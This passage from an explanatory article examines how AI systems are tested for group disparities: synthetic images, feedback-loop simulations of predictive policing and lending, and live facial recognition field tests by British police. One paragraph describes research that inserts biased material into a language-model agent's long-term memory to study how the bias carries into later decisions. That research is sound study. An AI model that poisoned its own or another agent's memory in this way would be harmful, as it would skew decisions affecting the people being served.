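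Balakrishnan and colleagues compared generated faces with real portraits. Classifiers made more errors on women than on men in both sets, and the generated faces were at least as difficult to classify as the real ones. Fewer than 10% of annotators' ratings were "fake" or "probably fake." But the two sets gave different results for skin tone, and images that looked realistic could still contain hidden changes, such as the earrings. Testing real photographs of light-skinned and dark-skinned women with equally short hair would help show which set was misleading.

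There is less evidence for simulated streets. *ARCANE-PedSynth* reports that a model could learn from its generated crossings, but cautions that this alone does not show that the results carry over to real roads. Another simple check would be to run the same eight detectors in a simulator and compare the results with those from the photographs that Li and colleagues labelled. If the detectors missed children no more often than adults at the same distances in the simulator, the simulator would probably be at fault.

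Using real footage to confirm a gap between groups found in simulation takes about as many people as measuring the gap in real footage from the start. Simulation therefore saves the most effort in conditions that testers cannot safely or easily film. Relying on its results there means assuming that the simulator is accurate in conditions where no one has checked it.

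## Simulating decisions and their effects over time

Some AI systems partly create the data they later receive, unlike a pedestrian detector tested on rendered streets, whose misses do not change who crosses next. Software that directs police patrols affects which streets produce crime records, and software that approves loans affects borrowers' credit histories. If the software then learns from those records or scores people on that history, this creates a feedback loop. A one-off test can miss a disparity that the loop has not yet produced.

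Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, introduces a Google toolkit for simulating such loops, since stored test data cannot show how today's decisions will affect tomorrow's applicants. A simulation needs five parts:

- a population, such as applicants with credit scores or districts with crime rates;
- a decision rule, such as a threshold for lending;
- a response, meaning what people do after the decision and what happens to them;
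- an update, which determines what enters the system's data;
- measures of disparity, taken at every step.

### Two districts with the same crime

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but police records show 11 offences in the first and 10 in the second. Every day the only patrol goes to the district with more recorded offences and records one more there. It never visits the second district, so after 100 days the first has 111 recorded offences and the second still has 10. The first district's share of the records has grown from 52%, which would not have raised concern, to 92%. Anyone who compares patrols with records will therefore conclude that the patrol is going to the right place.

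Now suppose the department picks the district at random each day, in proportion to the records. After 100 days, the records would average about 63 and 58, but individual runs vary a lot because a district that gets several early patrols becomes more likely to get later ones. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes this process as an urn of coloured balls, one colour per district. The department draws a ball, sends the patrol to that district and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds an offence, the department adds another ball of the same colour. With equal crime, the first district's long-run share follows a beta distribution set by the starting counts. For 11 and 10, that share ends up between 32% and 73% in 95% of runs. A tester who reported only the average would see an almost even split and miss how uneven the result could be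 in a real city, which gets only one run.

If patrols find an offence on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B, the odds that the next record comes from B are 1.1 times the ratio of B's existing records to A's. B's share of the records therefore drifts upwards, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100% in the very long run, although B has only 52% of the crime. Starting from ten records each and ignoring chance, B's share would reach 60% after about 1,400 records but 90% only after some 350 billion. With rates this close, chance in the early records matters far more than the drift. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when the software discards old records.

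The proposed correction discards some records before the software learns from them. If patrols go to A 90% of the time, the department keeps 10% of the offences they find in A and 90% of those they find in B. Let s be A's share of patrols, and let λA and λB be the chances of finding an offence on a visit to each district. The expected numbers of new records per day are:

A: s × λA × (1 − s)

B: (1 − s) × λB × s

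The factor s(1 − s) is the same for both districts, so their records arrive in the ratio λA to λB, which is the ratio of actual crime. The correction works only if patrols sometimes visit both districts. Under the rule in the first example, s is 1 and the department would discard every record.

Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol, commercial software based on the assumption that each crime temporarily raises the risk of others nearby, as earthquakes do. In simulations of 300 years of policing in two areas of Oakland, California, the share of patrols sent to each area varied widely between runs without the correction but stayed close to the right value with it.

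Residents' reports weaken the loop because they also come from places without patrols. If reports and patrol finds count equally, the urn formula gives one of the Oakland areas 60% of patrols when its crime would justify 57%. This error is small, but the formula assumes that residents report crime at the same rate everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá without that assumption. Districts where victims reported less got fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of how much crime they had. The correction has a similar weakness, because if officers search people more aggressively in one district, they will find more offences per visit there, and the correction will treat this as a real difference in crime.

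### Oakland and Baltimore

Kristian Lum and William Isaac had drawn attention to the problem in *To predict and serve?* (2016), which simulated drug policing in Oakland. They needed an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police, so they built a synthetic population. According to the American Mathematical Society, each synthetic resident had a gender, age, race, household income and home location based on the 2010 census. Lum and Isaac then used a 2011 national health survey to estimate the probability that someone with each profile had used illegal drugs.

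Drug use appeared widespread across the city, but police recorded drug crime mainly in a few neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on those police records. The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, according to The Markup (2021), a US news outlet, although surveys show similar rates of drug use across races. When the simulation added the offences that extra patrols would discover, the predictions moved substantially away from estimated drug use.

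The Markup notes that the study did not use predictions PredPol had made for a police force. The comparison also assumes that people commit drug offences where they live, as *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, from Lum's then employer, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), acknowledges. If many people buy or use drugs elsewhere, drug offences would be more geographically concentrated than the study estimated. Some critics asked about the police data, and HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) replied that it included both arrests and reports that led to no arrest.

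A result from one city may not hold in another. Semsar and colleagues used real crime records to simulate 300 days of policing in Baltimore. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, an older method that sends officers where past crimes were densest. They tested eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any offences. In the simulation, one officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, and two had a 75% chance.

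PredPol had the smallest gap in average police share between Black and white neighbourhoods in five of the eight settings. But in all eight, it spread officers less evenly across neighbourhoods over time, so it might look worse in a longer simulation. Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the software learned only from aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it learned from all crimes. A police force would therefore need to test the software with the crime types it plans to use.

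The Baltimore simulation treated recorded crime as all the crime there was, so it could not detect bias already in the records, the main subject of the Oakland study. It also applied a single reporting rate to every neighbourhood and assumed that patrols do not deter crime.

### Loans that lower credit scores

Lending decisions change people's circumstances as well as the records about them. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a bank that sets a credit-score threshold for each group. Borrowers who repay gain points and borrowers who default lose them. If the probability of repayment is ρ, the expected change in score is:

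(gain × ρ) − (loss × (1 − ρ))

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it can expect a profit only if that chance is above 80%.

| Chance of repaying | People in group A | People in group B | Expected change in score per loan |
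|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 630 | +52.5 |
| 70% | 20 | 0 | +7.5 |
| 40% | 60 | 270 | −60 |

A bank that wants only profit lends to everyone in the top row, which is 20% of group A and 70% of group B. Group A's average score, counting people who got no loan, rises by 10.5 points. If a regulator requires equal loan rates, group B has so many profitable borrowers that the bank profits most by lending to 70% of each group and accepting losses in group A. Thirty of the 50 extra borrowers in group A have only a 40% chance of repaying, and the group's average score falls by 6 points, even though a test on the day of the decisions would find equal loan rates.

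Lending to 40% of group A would have raised its average by 12 points, more than the profit-seeking bank did. As the loan rate increases, the average change in score rises to a peak and then falls, a relationship Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. A fairness rule's position on the curve depends partly on the size of the groups. If group B had 200 people in the same proportions, the bank would choose a loan rate of 40% for both groups, and the same rule would help group A.

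Liu and colleagues proved that requiring equal loan rates or equal true positive rates can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Equal true positive rates mean that the bank lends to the same share of the people who would repay in each group. In the example with 900 people in group B, this rule is worse for group A than equal loan rates, because it raises group A's loan rate to 78% and lowers its average score by almost 11 points. In other populations it is the safer rule. If the bank underestimates group A's ability to repay, both rules are less likely to cause harm, because the bank was lending too little to that group before.

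Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender could choose the loan rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores within a limit on lost profit, instead of equalising rates. This would avoid the harm in the example, but only if the lender can predict how loans affect scores.

### One round and many rounds

Liu and colleagues studied a single round of lending, and in 2020 D'Amour and colleagues used ML-fairness-gym to extend the analysis to many rounds. Srinivasan reports that, compared with maximising profit, equalising true positive rates widened the gap in credit scores but gave the disadvantaged group many more loans. Scores alone can't show whether the group was better off, because that also depends on how much a loan is worth to someone whose score may fall.

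The bank also kept true positive rates equal at every step but not over the whole period. Suppose the bank lends to 80% of good applicants in each group in the first year and 50% in the second. Group A has 100 good applicants in the first year and 10 in the second, while group B has 10 and then 100. Over both years, the bank lends to 85 of 110 good applicants in group A (77%) but 58 of 110 in group B (53%). An auditor who checked each year separately would find no disparity.

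Simulating a longer period can also turn a bad result into a good one. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated lending with US credit scores and found that equal loan rates temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off. Liu and colleagues made no claim about later rounds, so this does not contradict their result. They chose one round partly because changes in the wider economy may matter more than the lending rule over longer periods.

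### Changing the assumptions

Every result so far depends on assumptions about behaviour. The lending example assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a person's score and that being refused one leaves it unchanged. The next table shows the average change in group A's score at three loan rates when both assumptions are changed. A default still lowers the score by 150 points.

| Gain for repaying | Loss for a refusal | 20% get loans (profit only) | 40% get loans | 70% get loans (equal rates) |
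|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0 | +3.8 | 0 | −22.5 |
| 75 | 0 | +10.5 | +12 | −6 |
| 150 | 0 | +24 | +36 | +27 |
| 75 | 50 | −29.5 | −18 | −21 |
| 150 | 50 | −16 | +6 | +12 |

Equal loan rates are worse for group A than profit-seeking in the first two rows and better in the other three, so the finding that they harm group A is not robust. Raising the loan rate from 20% to 40% helps in four of the five rows, which makes it a safer recommendation. Raising it further to 70% helps only in the last row, where both assumptions change at once, so a tester who varied one assumption at a time would have missed that case.

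*FairSense* (2025) automates this kind of search. For each combination of design choices and outside conditions, it generates many random histories, then estimates which choices and conditions most affect long-term fairness. Its case studies cover lending, policing and scores for the risk of opioid misuse.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ran a similar comparison with 500,000 simulated applicants based on US credit data. They gave fairness a weight from 0 (only the lender's interests count) to 1 (only fairness counts), and measured fairness by the rejection rate of the group rejected more often, with a lower rate being fairer. They chose the best thresholds for each weight on the original population, then measured the results after one round of lending. For every weight below a critical value, some fairer policy was at least as good for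 both the lender and fairness, and better for one of them. This held whether repaying a loan added 37.5, 75 or 150 points to an applicant's credit score, but the critical weight rose from 0.09 to 0.19 to 0.27. When they instead defined fairness as equal rejection rates, with a gain of 75 points, the lender did best by ignoring fairness. That definition led the lender to refuse more white applicants, who were the majority.

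In one version of the same study's simulation, credit scores could never rise, and each default lowered them by 150 points. A lender judged on the accuracy of its decisions then seemed to improve by lending to more Black applicants who were likely to default. This was an artefact of the measure. Defaulting made these borrowers less likely to repay in future, so more of the lender's later refusals counted as correct. The improvement disappeared when Valdrighi and colleagues counted only the lender's gains and losses on actual loans.

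Some simulations also let people stop applying. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulates lending in which groups that are repeatedly refused apply less often. When the lender aimed for equal true positive rates, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan and women gradually stopped applying. When it aimed to equalise the groups' wealth, nearly everyone received a loan and the lender kept two-thirds of its maximum profit. *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* (Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues) also lets applicants leave after unjust refusals or after seeing what happened to their peers.

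The Eutopia results favour generous lending partly because a simulated borrower who defaults neither gains nor loses anything, so too many loans can never make a group poorer. In the model by Liu and colleagues, all harm comes from losses from default. Rerunning Eutopia with realistic losses from default would show how much its results depend on the assumption that default is harmless to borrowers.

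Another useful check is to run the simulation without feedback. Semsar and colleagues describe an experiment by Chapman and colleagues (2022), who ran PredPol on crimes scattered at random. Clear hotspots formed within 48 simulated days, but none formed without the feedback, so the loop was necessary for them. The set-up may also have contributed, since police could visit only the ten top-ranked places, even if others ranked almost equally.

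### Real outcomes and language-model agents

Real data seldom shows which assumptions are right. Palit and colleagues point out that a typical credit dataset records what happened under one lending rule, so it cannot show how people would respond to another. It would be unethical for a lender to try out a rule it expects to harm people.

A randomised policing trial in Los Angeles offers a partial check. According to Semsar and colleagues, human analysts chose 20 hotspots on some days and an algorithm related to PredPol chose them on others. The researchers found no significant racial difference in arrests between the two kinds of day. This is evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts in the short term. The comparison would not reveal a bias that both shared, and the researchers did not examine whether patrols became more concentrated over time.

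The 2026 simulations of Baltimore and of lending start from real data but rely on assumptions about how patrols or loans affect later outcomes. An organisation with several years of records could check its simulation by starting it at a past date, applying the rule used at the time and comparing the simulated disparities with those that followed. A simulation that fails this check is a poor guide to the effects of any other rule. Even one that passes may be wrong about a new rule, because the new rule may provoke responses that the old one did not. Lenders could also measure how much scores change after a repayment, a default and a refusal, which would rule out some rows of the table above.

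Some researchers use language models to supply the responses. *Law in Silico* (2025) simulates a society in which members can bring lawsuits and a language model revises the law when cases expose gaps. A "corruption factor" randomly alters judgments, so researchers can study how unfair courts affect people's trust and willingness to claim their rights. The agents can react in ways that researchers did not specify in equations. However, a simulation over many rounds could compound errors like the poor match that Seshadri and colleagues found between simulated customers and speakers of African American Vernacular English.

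A language-model agent can also be the system under test. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) follows an agent through 100 interactions that it stores in memory and can consult later. The researchers insert biased material and test the agent's decisions along the way. They keep the test questions out of its memory so that measuring the bias does not add to it. Because the bias is inserted, the experiment can show how memory carries it into later decisions, but not how much would build up in ordinary use.

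## Volunteers in front of live police cameras

British police run live face recognition from vans and fixed cameras. Software compares each passing face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. When a comparison scores above a set threshold, the software raises an alert, and an officer decides whether to stop the person. No simulation reproduces all the light, movement and crowding on a busy street. Records from real deployments show whom the software flagged, but not how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed, because nobody knew those people were there. To count the misses, testers need people with known identities to walk past the cameras.

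### How a field test works

The National Physical Laboratory (2023) designed such a test for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, which used software from the Japanese company NEC. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reuses the data and describes the steps:

1. Recruit a mixed group. The laboratory used the same 401 extras and police cadets whose photographs it later used to test the Police National Database search. They included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people, with similar numbers of women and men in each group.
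2. Enrol their photographs. Staff photographed the volunteers as police photograph people in custody, facing the camera in even light. As in the database test, the laboratory added about 180,000 real custody photographs, balanced by ethnicity and sex. These filler images give the software wrong faces to choose from.
3. Send the volunteers through a real crowd. They joined five police deployments in July and August 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff, while about 130,000 other people passed the cameras. Each volunteer walked through about ten times.
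4. Log every pass. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge, which produced a record of 3,988 passes. Without that record, a pass on which the software never noticed a face would disappear from the results instead of counting as a miss.
5. Run the software twice on the recorded video. With the volunteers on the watchlist, the share of passes on which it identifies the right person is the true positive identification rate (TPIR). With only the filler images on the watchlist, every alert for a volunteer is wrong, and the share of passes that trigger one is the false positive identification rate (FPIR).
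6. Calculate both rates for each volunteer, then average them within each group.

The laboratory found that NEC's software had equitable false positive rates at thresholds of 0.6 or above. Essex Police later cited that figure in an impact assessment, although its cameras use software from a different company, Corsight. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch spotted the mistake. Each company's software scores faces differently, so a threshold that is safe for one product may not be safe for another.

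### Two tests of Corsight's software

Corsight's software scores each match from 1 to 100, and Essex Police set the threshold at 55. In March 2026 the laboratory published the results of running the software on the 2022 footage. That month the force published a second study, by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge. They had tested the system during a police deployment in Chelmsford in February 2025 by sending 188 paid actors past cameras on police vans.

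The Cambridge results in the table come from Biometric Update, Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, and Jennings's *Equality impact assessment* (2026). Stephen Jennings is the detective superintendent who authorises the force's deployments. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* gives the number of passes.

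| At threshold 55 | National Physical Laboratory | Cambridge |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | London and Cardiff, summer 2022 | Chelmsford, February 2025 |
| How the software ran | Later, on recorded video | Live, from police vans |
| Volunteers | 401 | 188 |
| Passes | 3,988 | 2,251 |
| TPIR | 89.3% | 50.7% |
| Ethnicity | Black men 94%, white men 86%; differences not significant | Black people identified significantly more often, about 10 points above white people |
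| Sex | Men 90%, women 88%; not significant | Men identified more often |
| False alerts | 7 | 6 |

The Cambridge result means that if 100 Black and 100 white people on the watchlist walked past, the cameras would identify about ten more of the Black people. A Black suspect would therefore face a higher risk of arrest than a white suspect on the same street. The watchlists also include missing people, and among them white people are at a disadvantage, because the cameras would overlook a missing white child more often than a missing Black child.

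### Why the laboratory's rate was so much higher

Conditions on the day clearly matter. Both studies found this, according to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, and in the laboratory's data the TPIR ranged from 84% to 93% between days with the same software and threshold. But that range is nine points, while the two studies are 39 points apart. Several differences in design could account for the rest:

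- Photographs: the laboratory enrolled a high-quality picture taken on the day of the walk, without glasses. Police watchlists also contain older and poorer pictures, which are harder to match.
- Weather: the laboratory's volunteers walked on bright summer days, though some wore sunhats and sunglasses. February usually brings weaker light, and scarves and hoods can cover part of a face.
- Instructions: the laboratory asked people to walk normally but not to look down at a phone or bunch together in a large group. The Cambridge design aimed to reproduce an ordinary deployment, in which people do both.
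- Cameras: the laboratory replayed video from the 2022 deployments, while the Cambridge actors walked past Essex's own equipment.
- Software version: the laboratory tested a version called Apollo 4, and Corsight altered its algorithm after seeing the Cambridge results. Essex Police describe both studies as tests of the algorithm they use, but updates or settings could still have differed.

The season, the place and the way the software ran all differed, but how much each contributed to the 39-point gap is conjecture. So is any effect of the photographs, the instructions or the software version. The method of analysis can explain little of the gap. The laboratory averaged the volunteers' individual rates instead of pooling all the passes, but nearly everyone walked the same number of times, so the two methods give almost the same result.

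According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the force's independent ethics committee sensibly advised the police not to ignore either study and to ask the two teams together why their results differed. A small experiment could also test whether the age of the watchlist photographs matters. Volunteers would walk past one van, and the testers would run the recorded video twice, once with same-day portraits on the watchlist and once with older pictures of the same people. Repeating the walk on a dull day would show the effect of light.

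### Do the tests disagree about ethnicity?

The laboratory tested whether the TPIR varied across six groups, defined by ethnicity and sex, by more than chance would explain. The p-value was 0.15, so if the software treated all six groups equally, differences this large would still arise 15% of the time, well above the usual 5% limit for significance. The Cambridge study did find a significant difference, but the two results do not necessarily contradict each other.

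The laboratory's TPIR was 90.8% for Black people and 87.6% for white people, a gap of 3.2 points (95% confidence interval about −1 to 7). Cambridge's ten-point gap lies outside that range, but a gap tends to shrink when nearly everyone succeeds, just as a lenient cut-off hid differences between job applicants. If match scores follow a bell curve and a harder test identifies 55% of Black people and 45% of white people, the group averages are a quarter of a standard deviation apart. In an easier test that identifies 87.6% of white people, the same difference would produce a rate of 92.0% for Black people, a gap of 4.4 points. The laboratory's result is compatible with a gap of that size, which its test had only a little over a 50% chance of detecting.

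Testing six groups at once also makes it harder to detect a difference between only two of them. Black men's TPIR was 7.8 points above white men's, with an interval from about 3 to 13 points. On its own, this comparison would give p of about 0.002. Reporting only that figure would be misleading, because these two groups had the highest and lowest rates of the six, and comparing all 15 possible pairs will often produce a large gap by chance. Multiplying p by 15, a strict correction, gives roughly 0.04, which is borderline evidence of a real difference, in the same direction as the Cambridge result.

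At a threshold of 40, the laboratory measured a TPIR of 97.4% for Black people and 94.2% for white people. This gap of 3.2 points was the same as at 55, but the differences between ethnic groups were now statistically significant (p = 0.043). The estimate was more precise at 40 because almost every volunteer's rate was close to 100%, so the rates varied less. The laboratory also ran many such tests without correcting for their number, so a p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence.

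Essex Police suggest that a lower threshold may reduce bias in correct identifications. In the laboratory's data, however, the gap between Black and white people stayed the same from 55 down to 40. The result might differ under the Cambridge conditions, because far more people went unrecognised there.

### When the same person walks past ten times

Ten passes by one person provide less information than one pass each by ten people. A person with a distinctive face and a good enrolled photograph may match every time, and someone with a long fringe may fail every time.

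The laboratory's figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces, was 0.9 points for the overall TPIR. If the 3,988 passes had been independent, it would have been about 0.49 points. The squared ratio of the two, called the design effect, is about 3.4, so the passes were worth only about 1,200 independent ones. The usual formula, in which m is the number of passes per person and ρ is the correlation between passes by the same person, is:

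design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With m = 10 and a design effect of 3.4, ρ is about 0.27. The laboratory avoided the problem by calculating one rate per volunteer and comparing volunteers instead of passes.

The Cambridge actors made about 12 passes each. If their passes were equally correlated, the design effect would be about 4, and treating every pass as independent would make the standard error half as large as it should be. Suppose all 2,251 passes were chances to identify someone on the watchlist, 536 of them by Black participants, and the gap between Black participants and everyone else was ten points. Treating the passes as independent would make the gap four standard errors wide. Allowing for repeated passes by the same actor would reduce this to two, the usual threshold for significance. The strength of the Cambridge finding therefore depends heavily on whether its statistical model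 allowed for repeated passes.

Repetition matters even more for false alerts. At threshold 55, the laboratory recorded seven false alerts. One Black woman triggered five of them, and one Asian man and one Black man triggered the other two. Black women made up 15% of the volunteers. If the seven alerts had been independent events, five or more would have involved Black women by chance only about once in 800 times. But the alerts came from just three people, and among three people picked at random from the volunteers, at least one would be a Black woman almost 40% of the time.

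The same problem affects Cambridge's six false alerts, four of which involved Black participants. They accounted for 23.8% of the passes. If the alerts were independent, the chance of four or more involving Black participants would be:

15 × 0.238⁴ × 0.762² + 6 × 0.238⁵ × 0.762 + 0.238⁶ ≈ 0.032

The terms are the chances of exactly four, five and six, and they add up to about 3%. The Cambridge report called the imbalance "unlikely to be due to chance alone" but, as Briefly notes, also described it as suggestive, not conclusive. Wilding and Booth write of six misidentified people, and if there really were six, the 3% figure is roughly right. But if one actor triggered all four alerts, those alerts are evidence about only one face. Reports of such tests should always give the number of different people affected as well as the number of alerts.

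### Errors too rare to compare

At a strict threshold, a test with 401 people produces too few false alerts to compare groups well. The table shows the laboratory's results with all 180,000 filler images on the watchlist.

| Threshold | False alerts | FPIR, Black women | FPIR, white women | TPIR, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 117 | 10.24% | 0.24% | 95.4% |
| 45 | 48 | 5.02% | 0% | 93.8% |
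| 50 | 21 | 2.67% | 0% | 91.7% |
| 55 | 7 | 0.83% | 0% | 89.3% |
| 60 | 2 | 0.33% | 0% | 86.7% |
| 63 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 83.1% |

At 40, the gap between Black and white women is ten points, with an interval from about 5.5 to 14.5, so chance is a very poor explanation. The ratio of more than 40 to 1 is much less certain because the white women's rate comes from two alerts, and its standard error implies that both involved the same woman.

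At 55, the laboratory found no significant difference in false alerts by sex, ethnicity or age. With only three people affected, it was very unlikely to find one. Two of the three were Black, which would happen about 19% of the time if false alerts were equally likely for every volunteer.

A better guess comes from the trend across all volunteers, whose FPIR roughly halved each time the threshold rose by 3.5 points. If the same held for Black women, their rate would fall from 10.24% at a threshold of 40 to about 0.5% at 55, close to the 0.83% observed. The disparity in false alerts therefore probably persists at 55, though at rates so low that few people experience it. Raising the threshold benefits Black women because the police wrongly stop fewer of them, but it does not show that the software has become equally good at telling their faces apart.

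### How the length of the watchlist changes the verdict

Each face on a watchlist adds a chance of a wrong match, so as long as errors are rare, a watchlist one-tenth as long produces about one-tenth as many false alerts. The TPIR hardly changes. The laboratory therefore tested with 180,000 faces, which made errors frequent enough to study, and scaled the results down to watchlist sizes that police might use.

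It calls a system equitable if the differences between groups are either not statistically significant or too small to matter. To judge which differences matter, it uses guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, which suggests the FPIR should stay below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. The next table applies the rule to Black women, who had the highest rate.

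| Threshold | FPIR, 18,000 faces | Verdict | FPIR, 1,800 faces | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.267% | Not equitable | 0.027% | Equitable |
| 45 | 0.502% | Not equitable | 0.051% | Equitable |
| 40 | 1.024% | Not equitable | 0.103% | Not equitable |

The software, the volunteers and the ratio between the groups' rates stay the same throughout. At thresholds of 45 and 50, only the length of the watchlist changes the verdict. Using an absolute limit is defensible because people are harmed by false alerts themselves, whatever the ratio between groups. But a system can then count as equitable even if nearly all its false alerts fall on one group. The verdict can also depend on a margin much smaller than the standard error. At a threshold of 40 with 1,800 faces on the watchlist, the software fails by 0.003 percentage points, and the standard error of that estimate is 0.023.

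Scaling down gives an average risk, and individual risks can be very different. The woman who triggered five false alerts probably resembles one or more people in the filler images. If a shorter watchlist leaves those people out, she may never trigger an alert, but if it includes them, the cameras could flag her on about half her walks. The method also assumes that the shorter watchlist has the same demographic mix. That mix affects each group's risk of a wrong match, as it does in searches of the police database.

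The length of the watchlist also affects how buyers should read a supplier's results. When Essex Police chose Corsight, the company provided figures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which measures how often software wrongly matches a single pair of faces. The rate was 0.0011 for Black women and 0.0005 for white women. Jennings describes this as a difference of just 6 in 10,000 comparisons. But the rate for Black women is more than twice as high, and the software compares each passer-by with every face on the watchlist. With 2,000 independent comparisons at those rates, about 89% of Black women and 63% of white women would trigger a false alert. Police use a much stricter threshold than the one in that test, so these percentages don't describe real deployments, but they show how a tiny difference per comparison can become a large one over a whole watchlist.

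Essex Police's website confuses the false-alert rates for two watchlists of different sizes. It puts the likelihood of a false alert at less than 0.2%, "equating to" fewer than one per 57,000 faces, but 0.2% is one in 500. The laboratory's figure of 0.17% was for a watchlist of 180,000 faces, and its estimate of one in 57,000 was for a watchlist of 1,800.

### Streets, cameras and ethnicity

Not all the volunteers in the laboratory's test attended every deployment, and more of the Black volunteers came on 28 July than on any other date. The TPIR was highest that day, at 93% at Piccadilly Circus, compared with 84% in Oxford Street on 7 July. Black volunteers may therefore have had a higher TPIR partly because they walked in a place where the software worked better for everyone.

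Suppose the software identifies 93% of people at Piccadilly Circus and 85% in Oxford Street, whatever their ethnicity. If 60% of the Black volunteers and 25% of the white volunteers walk at Piccadilly Circus, and the rest walk in Oxford Street, the overall rates will be 89.8% for Black volunteers and 87.0% for white volunteers. The 2.8-point gap in this invented example arises only because the groups are split differently between the two sites, and it is close to the 3.2 points the laboratory observed.

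Ethnicity could also have contributed to the differences between days, but it cannot fully explain them. Even if every volunteer on one day had been Black and every volunteer on another had been white, a 3.2-point gap between the groups would have accounted for only 3.2 of the nine points. Analysts can separate the effects of ethnicity and day by comparing groups within each day and then averaging the differences. Scheduling the same mix of people for every day is better still, because analysts cannot reliably compare the groups if hardly anyone from one of them attended.

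Cameras can have a similar effect. In 2019 Cynthia Cook and colleagues tested eleven face-recognition camera systems for the US Department of Homeland Security, running the same matching software on the pictures from each. Darker skin was associated with lower match scores, but the strength of the association varied by system, and it almost disappeared with the most accurate one. In the two British tests, by contrast, Black people had the higher TPIR. A police force that changes its cameras therefore has reason to test again, because the size and direction of a disparity may not hold for a different combination of cameras and software.

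### What Essex Police did

Essex Police began regular deployments in August 2024. Corsight had supplied results from a 2022 trial by the Department of Homeland Security, in which its software identified over 99.3% of people in every skin-tone group. The force also ran a trial with its own officers, who triggered no false alerts at a threshold of 45. It then chose a threshold of 55 to be safer. Neither trial indicated that the cameras might miss half the people on a watchlist.

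In October 2024 the software wrongly matched a passer-by in Southend with a picture uploaded as a thumbnail. The force replayed the day's footage at a threshold of 40 and got nine alerts instead of five. The four extra people looked like people on the watchlist, though Jennings calls the check inconclusive. The result fits the Cambridge report's recommendation that the force could safely lower the threshold.

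Three more false alerts followed between 18 and 26 August 2025, and deployments stopped on 26 August. Jennings links the pause to those alerts and to the Cambridge results. Poor picture quality does not fully explain the four false alerts since 2024, although the force blames it for all of them on its website. Jennings describes one of the August pictures as reasonable in quality. Another, a side view of a missing child, had a file size well above the recommended minimum. It produced a score of 75.46, so even a threshold of 63, at which there were no errors in the laboratory, would not have prevented the alert.

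During the pause, the force raised the minimum size of a face in the live video from 50 pixels to 60, and set a minimum width of 100 pixels for faces in uploaded pictures. Corsight told the force that it had reduced the disparity in correct identifications. The force also consulted Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, who advised against setting the threshold above 55 or, outside exceptional cases, below 50. He said that lowering it to 51 would raise identifications by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%, which was "not necessarily worth" it.

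That increase in false alarms matches the laboratory's results for a watchlist of 180,000 faces, but Essex's watchlists average about 2,000. At that size, the increase would be about one extra false alert per 39,000 passes, or roughly one per deployment. The gain in identifications might also be larger on the street than in the laboratory, since the cameras in Chelmsford missed many more people. The case for a threshold slightly below 55 is therefore stronger than it appears from Taylor's figures, although lowering it would probably expose Black women to more of the extra false alerts.

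The force kept the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. It maintains neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications. That reading is too favourable, given the four alerts out of six in the Cambridge test and the significant differences the laboratory found at thresholds of 50 and below. The website's figures for 16 deployments up to June 2026 total 145 alerts and 44 arrests, with no incorrect alerts. Later figures from a company announcement, reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, cover 353,000 scanned faces, also with no false match.

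At the laboratory's rate for 1,800 faces, that many scans would have produced about six false alerts, so the rate on the streets of Essex is probably lower. But a total for the whole crowd is weak evidence about a small group within it. If Black women were 1% of the people scanned, the expected number of false alerts for them at the laboratory's rate would be less than one, and there would probably be none even if their risk were far higher than everyone else's.

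Under the procedure that Essex Police (2026) introduced in April, the force reviews its interventions every quarter, and it has committed in its equality assessment to breaking them down by age, gender and ethnicity. These reviews could reveal a disparity in whom officers stop, but not in whom the cameras miss. The force also does not normally record the demographic make-up of its watchlists, so it cannot tell whether a group appears among the alerts more often than its share of the watchlist would predict. An earlier check of past deployments found no disparity in alerts or arrests, but it has the same weakness. Because the force has changed its image settings and Corsight has changed its algorithm, having volunteers walk past the vans in Chelmsford again would be the most direct way to find out whether the ten-point gap has closed.

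## Shadow runs and pilots: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

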